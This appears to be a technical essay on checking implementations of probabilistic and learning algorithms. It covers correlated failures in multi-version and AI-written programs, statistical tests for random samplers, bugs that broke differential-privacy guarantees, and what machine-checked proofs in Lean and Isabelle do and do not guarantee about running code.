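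Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

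Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. Their individual failure rates would give only about 126 such tests if the failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes near zero degrees, so with limited precision two different angles can appear equal. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts.

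Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 tests. Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed the same 323 and 613 others. A tester comparing only these two would have seen them disagree on at least the 613 tests where only version 20 failed. If both gave the same wrong answers on the other 323, the comparison would not have revealed any fault in version 8.

#### The replies

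Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment was too small and its methods too casual. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the final tests. They cited their own study of six versions, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, since different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also noted that the critics' specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the versions to differ. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports on a NASA-led project with 20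 versions, also rejected independence. One of the critics took part in that project.

The reply is convincing on the statistical question. The critics predicted that a better process would produce independent failures, but they had not measured whether it did. Better data might not settle the matter for the most demanding uses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption that failures are independent at the extreme reliability those uses require.

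Another objection matters more for differential testing. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, complained that Knight and Leveson counted two versions as failing together even if they gave different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a voting system without a majority answer has failed anyway. That is right for a system that has to keep running, but a tester only needs to see a disagreement, which two different wrong answers provide. The count of 1,255 joint failures therefore overstates how many errors a comparison would miss.

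Another reason to compare a predictor's probabilities rather than its guesses is that two wrong probabilities, written as exact fractions, will rarely match unless they come from the same mistake. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so comparing them can't reveal the error. For the same reason, it is better to compare an agent's computed values than its chosen actions.

#### Programs written by AI

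AI has made second implementations easy to produce, so the old question of whether separate implementations fail independently matters more. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with the original specification. They used 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. Of these, 27 made no errors in a million tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

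Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is often larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.5) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through all of them has a radius of 1.25. Changing the programming language did not prevent the mistake. Ron and colleagues looked at 146 pairs in which the two programs were written in different languages and both failed some tests. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed exactly the same tests.

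They nevertheless conclude that voting is useful, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of that drop comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs is about 173. Of the 11,844 groups that never failed, 10,296 contain at least two programs that never failed on their own.

A larger study suggests that using different models helps more than changing the language or the prompt. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. On ordinary inputs, 66 per cent of the pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, and on edge cases 72 per cent did. Voting among five programs raised reliability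 from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 per cent of that gain. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

Many of the 12 models were small or already dated, so newer ones would probably make fewer errors. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models in the study, but each still tended to repeat its own mistakes. Asking the model that wrote a toy implementation to write it again in Rust is therefore likely to give only limited protection against its mistakes.

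A second program is more likely to expose a mistake in the first if it uses a different method. Enumerating the suffix trees has so little in common with the recursion that the two programs are unlikely to share a mistake in the order of the past symbols or the weights of the trees. The parts they share, such as the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate, need a separate check against a bound or a published value.

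## How do you test a program that is random or only approximate?

If two exact programs for the same calculation disagree on any input, at least one of them is wrong. But many toy implementations draw random numbers, as the planner in MC-AIXI does when it averages simulated futures. Two runs of a correct random program can disagree, so a tester has to check how often each result occurs.

### Error rates for a random test

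Suppose a program simulates the two-coin mixture by drawing the next symbol at random. After the string 00, a correct program draws a 1 with probability 0.3. A single draw can't show that the program is wrong, because both symbols are possible. The tester has to repeat the draw many times and compare the share of 1s with 0.3.

A correct program can fail a statistical test by chance (a false alarm), and a faulty one can pass by chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm. In n independent draws, the probability that the observed share of an outcome differs from its true probability by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²).

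For a tolerance of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the tester solves 2e^(−0.005n) = 0.000001, which gives n = ln(2,000,000)/0.005, or about 2,900 draws. A false-alarm rate of one in a hundred would still take about 1,060 draws. Making the false-alarm rate 10,000 times stricter therefore less than triples the number of draws, but halving the tolerance quadruples it.

How often a test misses a bug depends on how far the bug moves the probability. The table shows this for three of the planted bugs from the property-based tests.

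| Planted bug | Probability of a 1 after 00 | Chance that 2,900 draws miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Never updates the weights | 0.5 | Practically zero |
| Ignores every second toss | 0.375 | About 0.3% |
| Updates twice after each toss | 0.256 | About 77% |

The last bug usually goes undetected because it changes the probability by only 0.044, which is within the tolerance. Detecting it reliably would require a tolerance of about 0.022 and 15,000 draws.

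Nobody knows the size of a bug in advance. To be safe, privacy auditors often use samples a hundred to a thousand times larger than necessary, according to *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues, 2026).

False alarms also add up across tests. If a suite checks 100 independent properties, each with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a correct program fails at least one of them 99.4 per cent of the time. If the rate is one in a million, a suite of 1,000 properties produces a false alarm in at most one run in a thousand. Lowering the rate for that whole suite to one in a million means dividing the rate for each property by 1,000, which raises the number of draws per property only from about 2,900 to 4,300. A property-based testing tool that tries 100 random inputs counts as 100 tests in this calculation.

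Checking the result after every new draw also raises the rate of false rejections. Kutta and colleagues simulated an analyst who applies a standard 5 per cent test after each new observation and stops at the first rejection. By 200 observations, the analyst had rejected a true hypothesis in about 24 per cent of the simulations, and this share approaches 100 per cent as the number of observations grows without limit. A tester who wants to stop early needs a sequential test, which accounts for the repeated checks. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) describes one that detected privacy violations in less than one full training run of a model.

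### Samplers with no known right answer

The test above uses the correct probability, 0.3, but for many programs nobody can calculate the correct probability. A Bayesian sampler, for example, starts with a prior distribution over unknown parameters and draws parameter values from the posterior, their distribution given the observed data. A toy mixture predictor with too many hypotheses to average might work this way.

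A single simulation can be a misleading test of a sampler, as Talts, Betancourt and colleagues explain in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). In such a test, you pick a true parameter, simulate data from it, and see whether the sampler recovers it. In the two-coin example, if the true coin is the 1/4 coin and it lands on 1 twice, a correct program gives the true coin a posterior probability of only 10 per cent. A program that ignores the data still gives it 50 per cent, and so looks better.

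#### Geweke's test

*Getting it right* (Geweke, 2004) compares two ways of drawing a parameter and data together. The first draws a parameter from the prior, then data given that parameter. In the second, the program under test draws a parameter given the current data, the tester draws new data given that parameter, and the two steps repeat. If the program is correct, both methods produce the same joint distribution in the long run. Geweke used the test to find and correct errors in two published articles.

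Suppose a program for the two coins uses prior weights of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.5 each. The direct method picks the 1/4 coin half the time, but the loop settles at 40 per cent, so the tester can see the fault without knowing any correct posterior.

The loop can take a long time to settle. With one toss per round, a correct program switches coins in three rounds out of eight. With 20 tosses, the data nearly always identify the coin, so the program switches only about once in 80 rounds. Small datasets therefore work better. Princeton LIPS's *Testing MCMC code, part 2*, a post by a machine-learning group, also points out that a failure doesn't show where the bug is, and advises running the test only after the unit tests pass.

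The tester also has to pair each parameter with the data the program saw before choosing it. If the tester instead pairs each coin with the tosses that came after it, a program that ignores the data and draws coins from the prior will pass, because the pairs are generated exactly as in the direct method. Pairing each coin with the earlier tosses exposes the bug.

#### Simulation-based calibration

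Talts and colleagues avoid the loop. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a true parameter from the prior.
2. Simulate data from it.
3. Have the program draw several values from its posterior for those data.
4. Count how many of these values are below the true one. This count is the rank.

Given the data, the true parameter and the program's draws should all come from the same distribution, so the true parameter is equally likely to have any rank among the draws. Over many simulations, every rank should be equally common.

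The pattern of a failure suggests what is wrong. The table assumes bell-shaped posteriors with the right centre and only two draws per simulation.

| Program's posterior | True value below both draws | Between them | Above both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half as wide as it should be | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Twice as wide as it should be | 28% | 44% | 28% |

Many samplers produce successive draws that resemble each other, which also makes extreme ranks too common. A tester can mistake this for a posterior that is too narrow. The usual remedy is to keep only some of the draws, such as every tenth one.

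A program that ignores the data and samples from the prior passes this test too. The true parameter also came from the prior, so its rank among the program's draws is still uniform. Several papers treated this as an unavoidable limit of the method. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that it comes from ranking only the parameters. They recommend also ranking the likelihood, the probability of the simulated data given a parameter value.

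With the two coins and a single toss, the true coin matches the toss better three times in four. A program that ignores the toss picks the better match half the time. If this program makes one draw per simulation and the tester breaks ties at random, the true coin's likelihood ranks above the drawn coin's 62.5 per cent of the time, instead of the 50 per cent expected from a correct program. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,900 simulations are enough to detect this difference with a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

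Modrák and colleagues tested samplers with several bugs on a small model with two correlated parameters. When the sampler ignored all the data, they could detect the bug from the likelihood after a handful of simulations. When it ignored one data point in three, detection took about 20 simulations. When it ignored one in 20, the discrepancy in the overall likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations, although they could detect the bug fairly quickly from the likelihood of the ignored point alone. Another sampler got each parameter right separately but lost the correlation between them. It passed when they ranked the parameters one at a time, but failed when they ranked either the likelihood or the sum of the two parameters.

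They also prove that every wrong posterior fails the check for some quantity that depends on both data and parameters. Computing the quantity used in their proof requires the correct posterior, so in practice the tester has to guess which quantities will be sensitive to an error. This method and Geweke's both compare the sampler with a separate program that generates data, so neither can detect an error if both programs contain the same misreading of the model.

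### Privacy guarantees that code broke

Differential privacy is the best-documented case of a proven guarantee failing in code. A random program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record and any set of outputs, the probability of an output in that set under one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean the output reveals less about whether any one person's record was in the data.

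#### Noise that was too small

*Debugging Differential Privacy* audited a training method with a claimed privacy loss (ε) of 0.21, at a δ of 0.00001, and refuted the claim. The researchers trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image. They tried to guess from each model's loss on that image whether the model had trained on it. They guessed "yes" for 4,922 of the models that had and 174 of those that had not, a ratio of 28. The claimed ε allows a ratio of about 1.23. After accounting for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79.

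They had chosen the image and the cut-off for the loss by trial and error, which could have made chance differences look real, so they discarded every model from that stage and trained new ones for the test. They estimate that a much smaller sample of 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99 per cent confidence.

The cause was a mistake in the sensitivity, which is the most that one example can change the quantity the program adds noise to. The code divided the sensitivity by the number of examples in a batch, although an earlier step had already accounted for the batch size. With batches of 4,096 examples, this made the noise 4,096 times too small. Checking an invariant would have revealed the mistake without any statistics. The total change from a batch should never exceed the batch size times the sensitivity, but in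 this code it did.

#### Shuffling where the proof has sampling

Proofs about private training usually assume Poisson subsampling, in which each record enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. Most training code shuffles the records and cuts them into batches of equal size, which is faster. The 2016 paper that introduced the training method also shuffled the records, but stated that its analysis assumed Poisson subsampling "for ease of analysis".

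Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, compared shuffling with Poisson subsampling for one pass over the data in 10,000 steps. At one noise level, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson subsampling but above 10.99 with shuffling, which raises the bound on probability ratios from about 7 to at least 59,000. This is partly because, with batches of fixed size, the results for the other batches can reveal which batch contains a person's record. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, also found substantial gaps for several passes and described a practical way to do Poisson subsampling on large datasets.

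These are worst-case calculations, but the gap also appears in trained models. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, audited a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1.0. They measured lower bounds on ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000. An auditor who tried only the larger batches would have found no violation, but the true ε could still have been above 1.0.

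The mismatch between theory and practice persists. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) says that many large-scale implementations still shuffle their data for efficiency. Theorists have begun to analyse methods closer to practice, and *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives tight bounds for random allocation, which serves as a stand-in for shuffling.

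#### Gaps between floating-point numbers

A common way to make a count private is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which programs usually generate by taking the logarithm of a random number. The privacy proof assumes real numbers, but programs use floating-point numbers. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, showed that some outputs then never occur, and that the missing outputs depend on the true count. In one example, the output 1.5 + 2 × 2^−52 is possible if the true count is 1 but not if it is 0, while 1.5 + 3 × 2^−52 is possible if the count is 0 but not if it is 1. Either output reveals which of the two counts is correct, so the program is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε.

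All four general-purpose privacy systems then available had this weakness. Even with a nominal ε of one millionth, a single output ruled out one of two neighbouring databases almost 40 per cent of the time. Mironov reconstructed a database of 18,000 records from one of the systems with fewer than 1,000 queries. Comparing histograms of the noise would not have revealed the problem, because the gaps are far narrower than the bars.

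Rounding the noise before adding it doesn't help, because two true answers can differ by less than the rounding unit. Mironov's remedy rounds the result after adding the noise and limits it to a fixed range. In *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit*, Susag and Hsu (2026) checked the textbook method and Mironov's remedy by computing every possible output and its exact probability. Their tool found a counterexample for the textbook method and proved that the remedy is private. The result applies to 16-bit numbers, while most programs use 64-bit ones.

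#### Recent audits

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, report 13 privacy violations in an audit of 12 open-source libraries. They avoid most statistical testing by controlling the randomness. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise, then runs it on a neighbouring dataset and replays those outputs. Everything outside the noisy steps should be identical in both runs, and the inputs to those steps should differ by no more than the declared sensitivity.

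One library limited extreme values in the data, as its proof required, but then computed the result from the original data. Another declared a sensitivity below the correct value of 4. The original research code had the right value, so the mistake probably arose when developers moved the algorithm into the library.

A clean result from this tool covers only the datasets and execution paths tested. Black-box testing would not give a stronger result. Gilbert and McMillan (2018) prove in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* that verifying privacy from outputs alone takes an infeasible number of runs at the privacy levels researchers usually consider reasonable. According to *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026), Chourasia and colleagues audited Apple's framework and found several vulnerabilities caused by its finite representation of numbers.

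### Separating sampling, truncation and rounding

A bug in an approximate program can hide behind sampling, truncation or rounding error, so a tester should measure each one separately.

For example, a planner might estimate an agent's discounted reward when each step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each reward is weighted at 95 per cent of the one before, and the weights over an infinite future add up to 1, so the correct value is 0.5. The planner simulates 100 futures of 59 steps each and averages the results.

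Repeated runs of the planner with different random draws will typically vary by about 0.008 when each run averages 100 futures. With 400 futures, the variation should halve, because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. If the program mistakenly resets its random-number generator before every future, all the futures in a run are identical and the variation stays at 0.08 however many there are. The tester can remove sampling error altogether by cutting the horizon to ten steps and enumerating all 1,024 possible futures. The exact average is then 0.2006, and a sampled estimate at that horizon should converge to it.

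**Truncation.** Sampling more futures won't bring the estimate to 0.5, because the planner ignores everything after step 59. A correct planner's estimate settles at 0.476. Suppose another planner has a bug that discounts the first reward, which should count in full. The table shows each planner's average estimate, without sampling error.

| Steps ahead | Correct planner | Planner with the bug |
|---|---|---|
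| 59 | 0.476 | 0.452 |
| 118 | 0.499 | 0.474 |
| 236 | 0.500 | 0.475 |

A tester who saw only the 0.475 in the last row could easily blame truncation, since the correct planner gives nearly the same value at 59 steps. By the theory, every 59 extra steps should cut the truncation error by a factor of about 20. The correct planner's error falls from 0.024 to 0.001, but the faulty planner's error stops falling at 0.025.

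To isolate rounding error, the tester can run the planner twice on the same draws, once with floating-point numbers and once with exact fractions. Sampling and truncation affect both runs equally, so any difference comes from rounding. Fixing the seed, the number that initialises the random-number generator, is usually enough to repeat the draws. But if the program compares each draw with a probability it has calculated, a tiny rounding difference can change one outcome and make the two runs diverge. Recording the outcomes in one run and replaying them in the other avoids this.

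Testing with a fixed seed is a poor substitute for the statistical test, because it checks only one sequence of random draws. If the tester tries new seeds until the program passes, the calculated error rates no longer apply.

Rounding error is usually tiny, but it can build up. Mironov describes a program that adds a list of numbers from left to right. The first number is 2^30, and each of the other 2^30 numbers is −2^−23. The program correctly returns 2^30 − 128. If the first number is increased by 1, the running total moves into a range where floating-point numbers are twice as far apart, and every subtraction rounds back to the same total. The program then returns 2^30 + 1, so increasing the input by 1 increases the output by 129, whereas with exact fractions the output would increase by 1.

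## What does a machine-checked proof establish about the code that runs?

A researcher can use a proof assistant to prove that a property such as dominance holds for strings of every length. But the proof may be about the idealised theory, an algorithm or a single output, none of which is the program that runs.

### How a proof assistant works

The user writes definitions, a theorem and the main steps of a proof in a formal language, and search tools fill in the smaller steps. A small program called the kernel then checks everything against the rules of logic. In Isabelle, as Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) explain in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, only the kernel can produce a theorem, so a bug in a search tool can cause an error message but not a false theorem. Lean also stores the complete proof, so other programs can check it again.

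The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one its author intended. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and doesn't reveal the mistake.

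Three kinds of proof are relevant to a toy implementation. The last column assumes the trusted base is sound. The trusted base is everything that must be right, without proof, for the result to mean what people think it means.

| Subject of the proof | What it establishes about a running program |
|---|---|
| The ideal | Nothing |
| An algorithm, from which the proof assistant generates code | Every output of that code is right |
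| A checker for another program's answers | Every answer that the checker accepts is right |

### Proofs about the ideal

Milovanov's library, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, covers Solomonoff induction and nearly all the numbered theorems in a textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, the theory of shortest programs. The false lemma mentioned earlier concerns a predictor that, after seeing data x, selects the hypothesis Q that minimises 3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x), which balances simplicity against fit. The library gives corrected error bounds for some classes of hypotheses. It also changes a construction from a 2014 paper by Cai, Downey and colleagues, where the printed proof of a lemma appears to have a gap, though they have not confirmed this.

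Nobody can run Milovanov's predictor, because it uses K(Q), the length of the shortest program for Q. Lean accepts a definition of K because a shortest program for Q must exist. The definition gives no way to find that program, so the user has to mark it "noncomputable", and Lean will not compile it. Any toy implementation is therefore a separate program, which the library's theorems don't cover.

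A guarantee for the toy requires a theorem about the toy itself, which is feasible to prove for a small mixture. Suppose the program stores a weight for each coin. After each new symbol, it multiplies each weight by the probability that coin gave the symbol, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The proof shows that after any string x, the stored weight of coin ν is w × ν(x)/ξ(x), where w is its prior weight and ξ(x) is the mixture's probability for x. This holds before the first toss, and if it holds after x, the update rule makes it hold after one more symbol. Dominance follows because ξ(x) is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w × ν(x).

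The argument must work for every step, so it fails for the earlier program that switches to predicting 1/2 after twenty steps. The proof must also handle the case where every hypothesis gives x probability zero, which causes a division by zero. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so the predictor would give both symbols probability 0 without raising an error.

### A utility theorem and its alignment claims

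The Lean code in the 18 May 2025 version of *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) establishes much less than "a rigorous foundation for AI alignment", which is how the paper describes its proof of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Under the theorem, if a person's preferences between lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) satisfy a few axioms, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

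The problem is Li's continuity axiom, which is stronger than the usual one. Under the usual axiom, if someone strictly prefers lottery p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r must be better than q and another must be worse. Li's version also applies when p and q tie. In Li's example, a person prefers a holiday in Paris to one in a remote village. If p and q are both Paris and r is the village, the axiom requires some gamble between Paris and the village to be strictly better than Paris. But Li's independence axiom implies that every such gamble is strictly worse than Paris.

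Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy both axioms. The theorem is true, but it applies only to such an agent, whose preferences can be represented by assigning everything a utility of 0. Li presents the changed axiom as more precise than the original.

The definitions for alignment have similar problems.

| Li's description | What the printed code contains |
|---|---|
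| "provable upper bounds on catastrophic outcomes" | For any lottery that risks a catastrophe, some lottery is at least as good. Every lottery is as good as itself, so this always holds |
| The AI respects clear human preferences | If humans consider q at least as good as p, the AI must consider p at least as good as q |
| A proof that learned reward models have rational preferences | An added axiom with no proof |
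| Extracted code that assigns Apple shares a utility of 0.85 | A placeholder that returns 0 for everything. The value 0.85 appears only in a comment |

The second row is based on the assumptions that the code lists the two lotteries in the same order for human preferences as for the AI's, and that human preferences are consistent. Under these assumptions, the requirement is backwards. The definition of an aligned AI also includes the faulty continuity axiom, so only an AI that is indifferent between all outcomes, including catastrophes, can satisfy the definition.

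The added axiom in the third row is also false as printed. The code allows a reward model whose preferences are unrelated to its utility function. Suppose a model ranks lottery p above q and makes no other comparisons, and its training data consist of that one comparison. This model meets all the axiom's conditions, so the axiom implies that it can compare any two lotteries, which contradicts its definition. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so Lean will accept a proof of any statement once this axiom is added.

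These mistakes can occur even if Lean has no faults. Readers can find them by working through the definitions with two or three outcomes, much as a tester would look for a small counterexample.

### Proving an algorithm and generating its code

A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent in a world with known rules. In each state, the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, which may depend on chance. Value iteration is a method for finding a good policy. It starts with a guess at the value of each state and repeatedly updates it. Each update sets a state's value to the highest total, over all actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted average value of the next state.

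Suppose a problem has one state and one action, which gives a reward of 1, and each reward counts for 95 per cent of the one before. The correct value is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20. Value iteration starts with the estimate v = 0 and repeatedly replaces v with 1 + 0.95v.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved in Isabelle that these updates converge to the optimal values for any finite process. They also proved that if the program stops once an update changes every value by less than ε(1 − λ)/(2λ), where λ is the discount factor, the resulting policy is within ε of the best. With λ = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, this limit is about 0.0013, and in the one-state example the program makes 131 updates and returns 19.98. A programmer aiming for an accuracy of 0.05 might instead stop as soon as the change is below 0.05. That program makes 60 updates and returns 19.08.

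In *CertRL*, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) had earlier used Coq to prove that value iteration converges in the limit. A programmer could not work out when to stop from a limit theorem alone. They also proved a result about runs of n steps, which is closer to what programs do. One of their examples is a turtle on a five-by-five grid that, a quarter of the time, moves in the opposite direction to the one it chose. They proved that this example meets the definition of a Markov decision process, so the theorems apply to it. However, they did not produce efficient code from the proofs.

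Schäffeler and Abdulaziz did this by refinement. They first proved the theorems for an algorithm that used mathematical sets and functions. They then replaced the sets and functions with data structures that a computer can store, such as arrays and search trees, and proved that the algorithm remained correct. Isabelle translated the final version into the programming language Standard ML. The definitions and proofs take about 13,000 lines.

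The work also exposed gaps in a standard textbook by Martin Puterman. The book does not prove that Gauss-Seidel value iteration, which uses each new value as soon as it is available, produces a policy within ε of the best. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz had to change the algorithm's last step to prove this, so their theorem doesn't cover a program that follows the textbook exactly.

#### Real numbers, fractions and floating point

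The theorems are about real numbers, which a program can't handle exactly in general. The verified code uses exact fractions instead, but these grow longer with every update.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz measured the loss of performance on 47 problems from a planning competition, allowing four hours and 4 GB of memory for each. PRISM is an established program without a correctness proof.

| Program | Arithmetic | Does the proof cover the answer? | Problems solved |
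|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, value iteration | Floating point | No | 35 |
| Verified value iteration | Fractions | Yes | 24 |
| The same algorithm | Floating point | No | 41 |
| Unverified solver, then verified code | Floating point, then fractions | Yes | 40 |

The floating-point version loses its guarantee because rounding can trigger the stopping rule before the answer is accurate. In the one-state example, suppose the program rounds every value to one decimal place. It gets stuck at 19.0 or 19.1, depending on how it rounds ties. Because the value no longer changes, the program stops and reports that its answer is accurate, although the error is about 1. Ordinary floating-point numbers have about 16 digits, which makes the error far smaller, but the proof still doesn't apply.

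Selsam, Liang and Dill made a different compromise in Certigrad (2017), a machine-learning system written in Lean. They proved that the gradients it samples have the correct average if it computes with real numbers, but they ran it with floating-point numbers. Such a proof would rule out the mistaken KL gradients described earlier, because those come from the formula rather than from rounding. This compromise is sensible for many toy implementations, provided the researcher measures the rounding error separately.

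### Checking each answer instead

The last row of the table combines speed with a guarantee. An unverified Rust program computes approximate values in floating point and passes them to the verified code as a starting guess. The stopping rule works for any guess, so one exact update may be enough.

In the one-state example, suppose the fast program proposes 19.99. The verified code computes 1 + 0.95 × 19.99 = 19.9905, a change of 0.0005, and accepts the guess. If a bug made the fast program propose 25, the update would give 24.75, a change too large to accept, so the verified code would keep iterating until it reached a good answer. A bug in the fast program can therefore waste time but can't cause a wrong answer.

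*Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2024) applies the same idea to processes with too many states to list. Its example is a ring of computers, each working or broken, so every added computer doubles the number of states. The algorithm approximates the value of a state by a weighted sum of simple functions. It finds the weights by solving a linear program, which means minimising or maximising a sum subject to linear limits.

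Good solvers for linear programs are complicated, so proving one correct would take much more work than checking its solutions. Suppose the task is to maximise x + y, subject to x + 2y ≤ 4 and 3x + y ≤ 6, and the solver returns x = 8/5 and y = 6/5, with a total of 14/5. It also returns the multipliers 2/5 and 1/5. The checker confirms that the point satisfies both limits. It then multiplies the first limit by 2/5 and the second by 1/5 and adds them, which gives x + y ≤ 14/5. No point satisfying both limits can exceed this total, so the solution is optimal. If the solver had returned x = 1 and y = 1, no valid multipliers would have given a bound of 2, and the checker would have rejected the answer.

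The verified program handled a ring of 19 computers, with about half a million states, in 92 seconds, of which the linear programs took 30. For larger rings, the solver could not find an exact solution. This is the usual limitation of certification, which guarantees that accepted answers are right but not that there will be an answer.

The accuracy guarantee is also fairly loose. If the weights converge, the error in the values is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times a quantity the program reports, where γ is the discount factor. The experiments used γ = 0.9, so a reported figure of 0.1 guarantees only that the values are within 1.8 of the optimum.

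Two-thirds of the project's roughly 20,000 lines concern code generation, which suggests how much work remains after the algorithm is proved correct. The proof also assumes that the outside solver always returns the same output for the same input, because Isabelle treats it as a mathematical function. A solver that sometimes returned a different optimal solution would violate this assumption. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz point out that their solver is deterministic and that their algorithm never compares two solutions.

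### What stays in the trusted base

Several things can still go wrong when every proof is valid.

| Part of the trusted base | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| The statement | Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros allowed |
| The definitions | Li's continuity axiom |
| Added axioms | Li's axiom about learned rewards |
| The kernel | A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture |
| Code generation and the compiler | A Lean text function that behaved differently once compiled |
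| The runtime, which supports the compiled program | A memory error in Lean's runtime |
| Input and output | A crash in lean-zip's archive reader |

The last two examples come from lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Lean's chief architect, De Moura (2026), summed up the result in the lecture *Lean* as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems establishes that compressing any input smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy this theorem, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that the compressed output is smaller.

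kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with over 105 million automatically generated inputs. They revealed no memory errors in the verified code. But a 156-byte file with a false size in its header could make Lean's runtime reserve far too little memory and then write past the end of it. The runtime is part of every compiled Lean program. A similar file crashed the part of lean-zip that reads archives, about which nobody had proved anything. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's solver also reads its problems through unverified code, so a mistake there could give it the wrong problem to solve.

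Earlier studies found the same pattern. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems, mostly where verified and unverified parts met. For a small predictor, this suggests testing should concentrate on the code that reads the data, sets the prior weights and prints the results.

A proof is about a function's definition, but the computer runs the compiled version. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a case where the two differed. According to the function's definition, reading one byte at an enormous position in a text gives an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. A user could therefore have proved that a program had a property, then run the program and seen it violate that property. Lean can also accept the output of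 compiled code as a step in a proof, so Trail of Bits could combine the two results into a contradiction and "prove" Fermat's theorem. When a proof uses compiled code in this way, Lean includes an extra axiom in its list of the axioms the proof depends on. The Lean team has fixed the function.

#### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The proof was invalid because it exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. Nanoda, a separately written checker, also accepted it. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writes that no independent checker is known to have caught an error that a kernel missed, and doubts that storing complete proofs for independent checking is worthwhile.

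The details are more favourable to independent checking. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, nanoda did make the check that the kernel lacked. Only an out-of-date copy of nanoda accepted the false proof, through a second, unrelated bug that its developer had fixed a week before anyone reported the kernel bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

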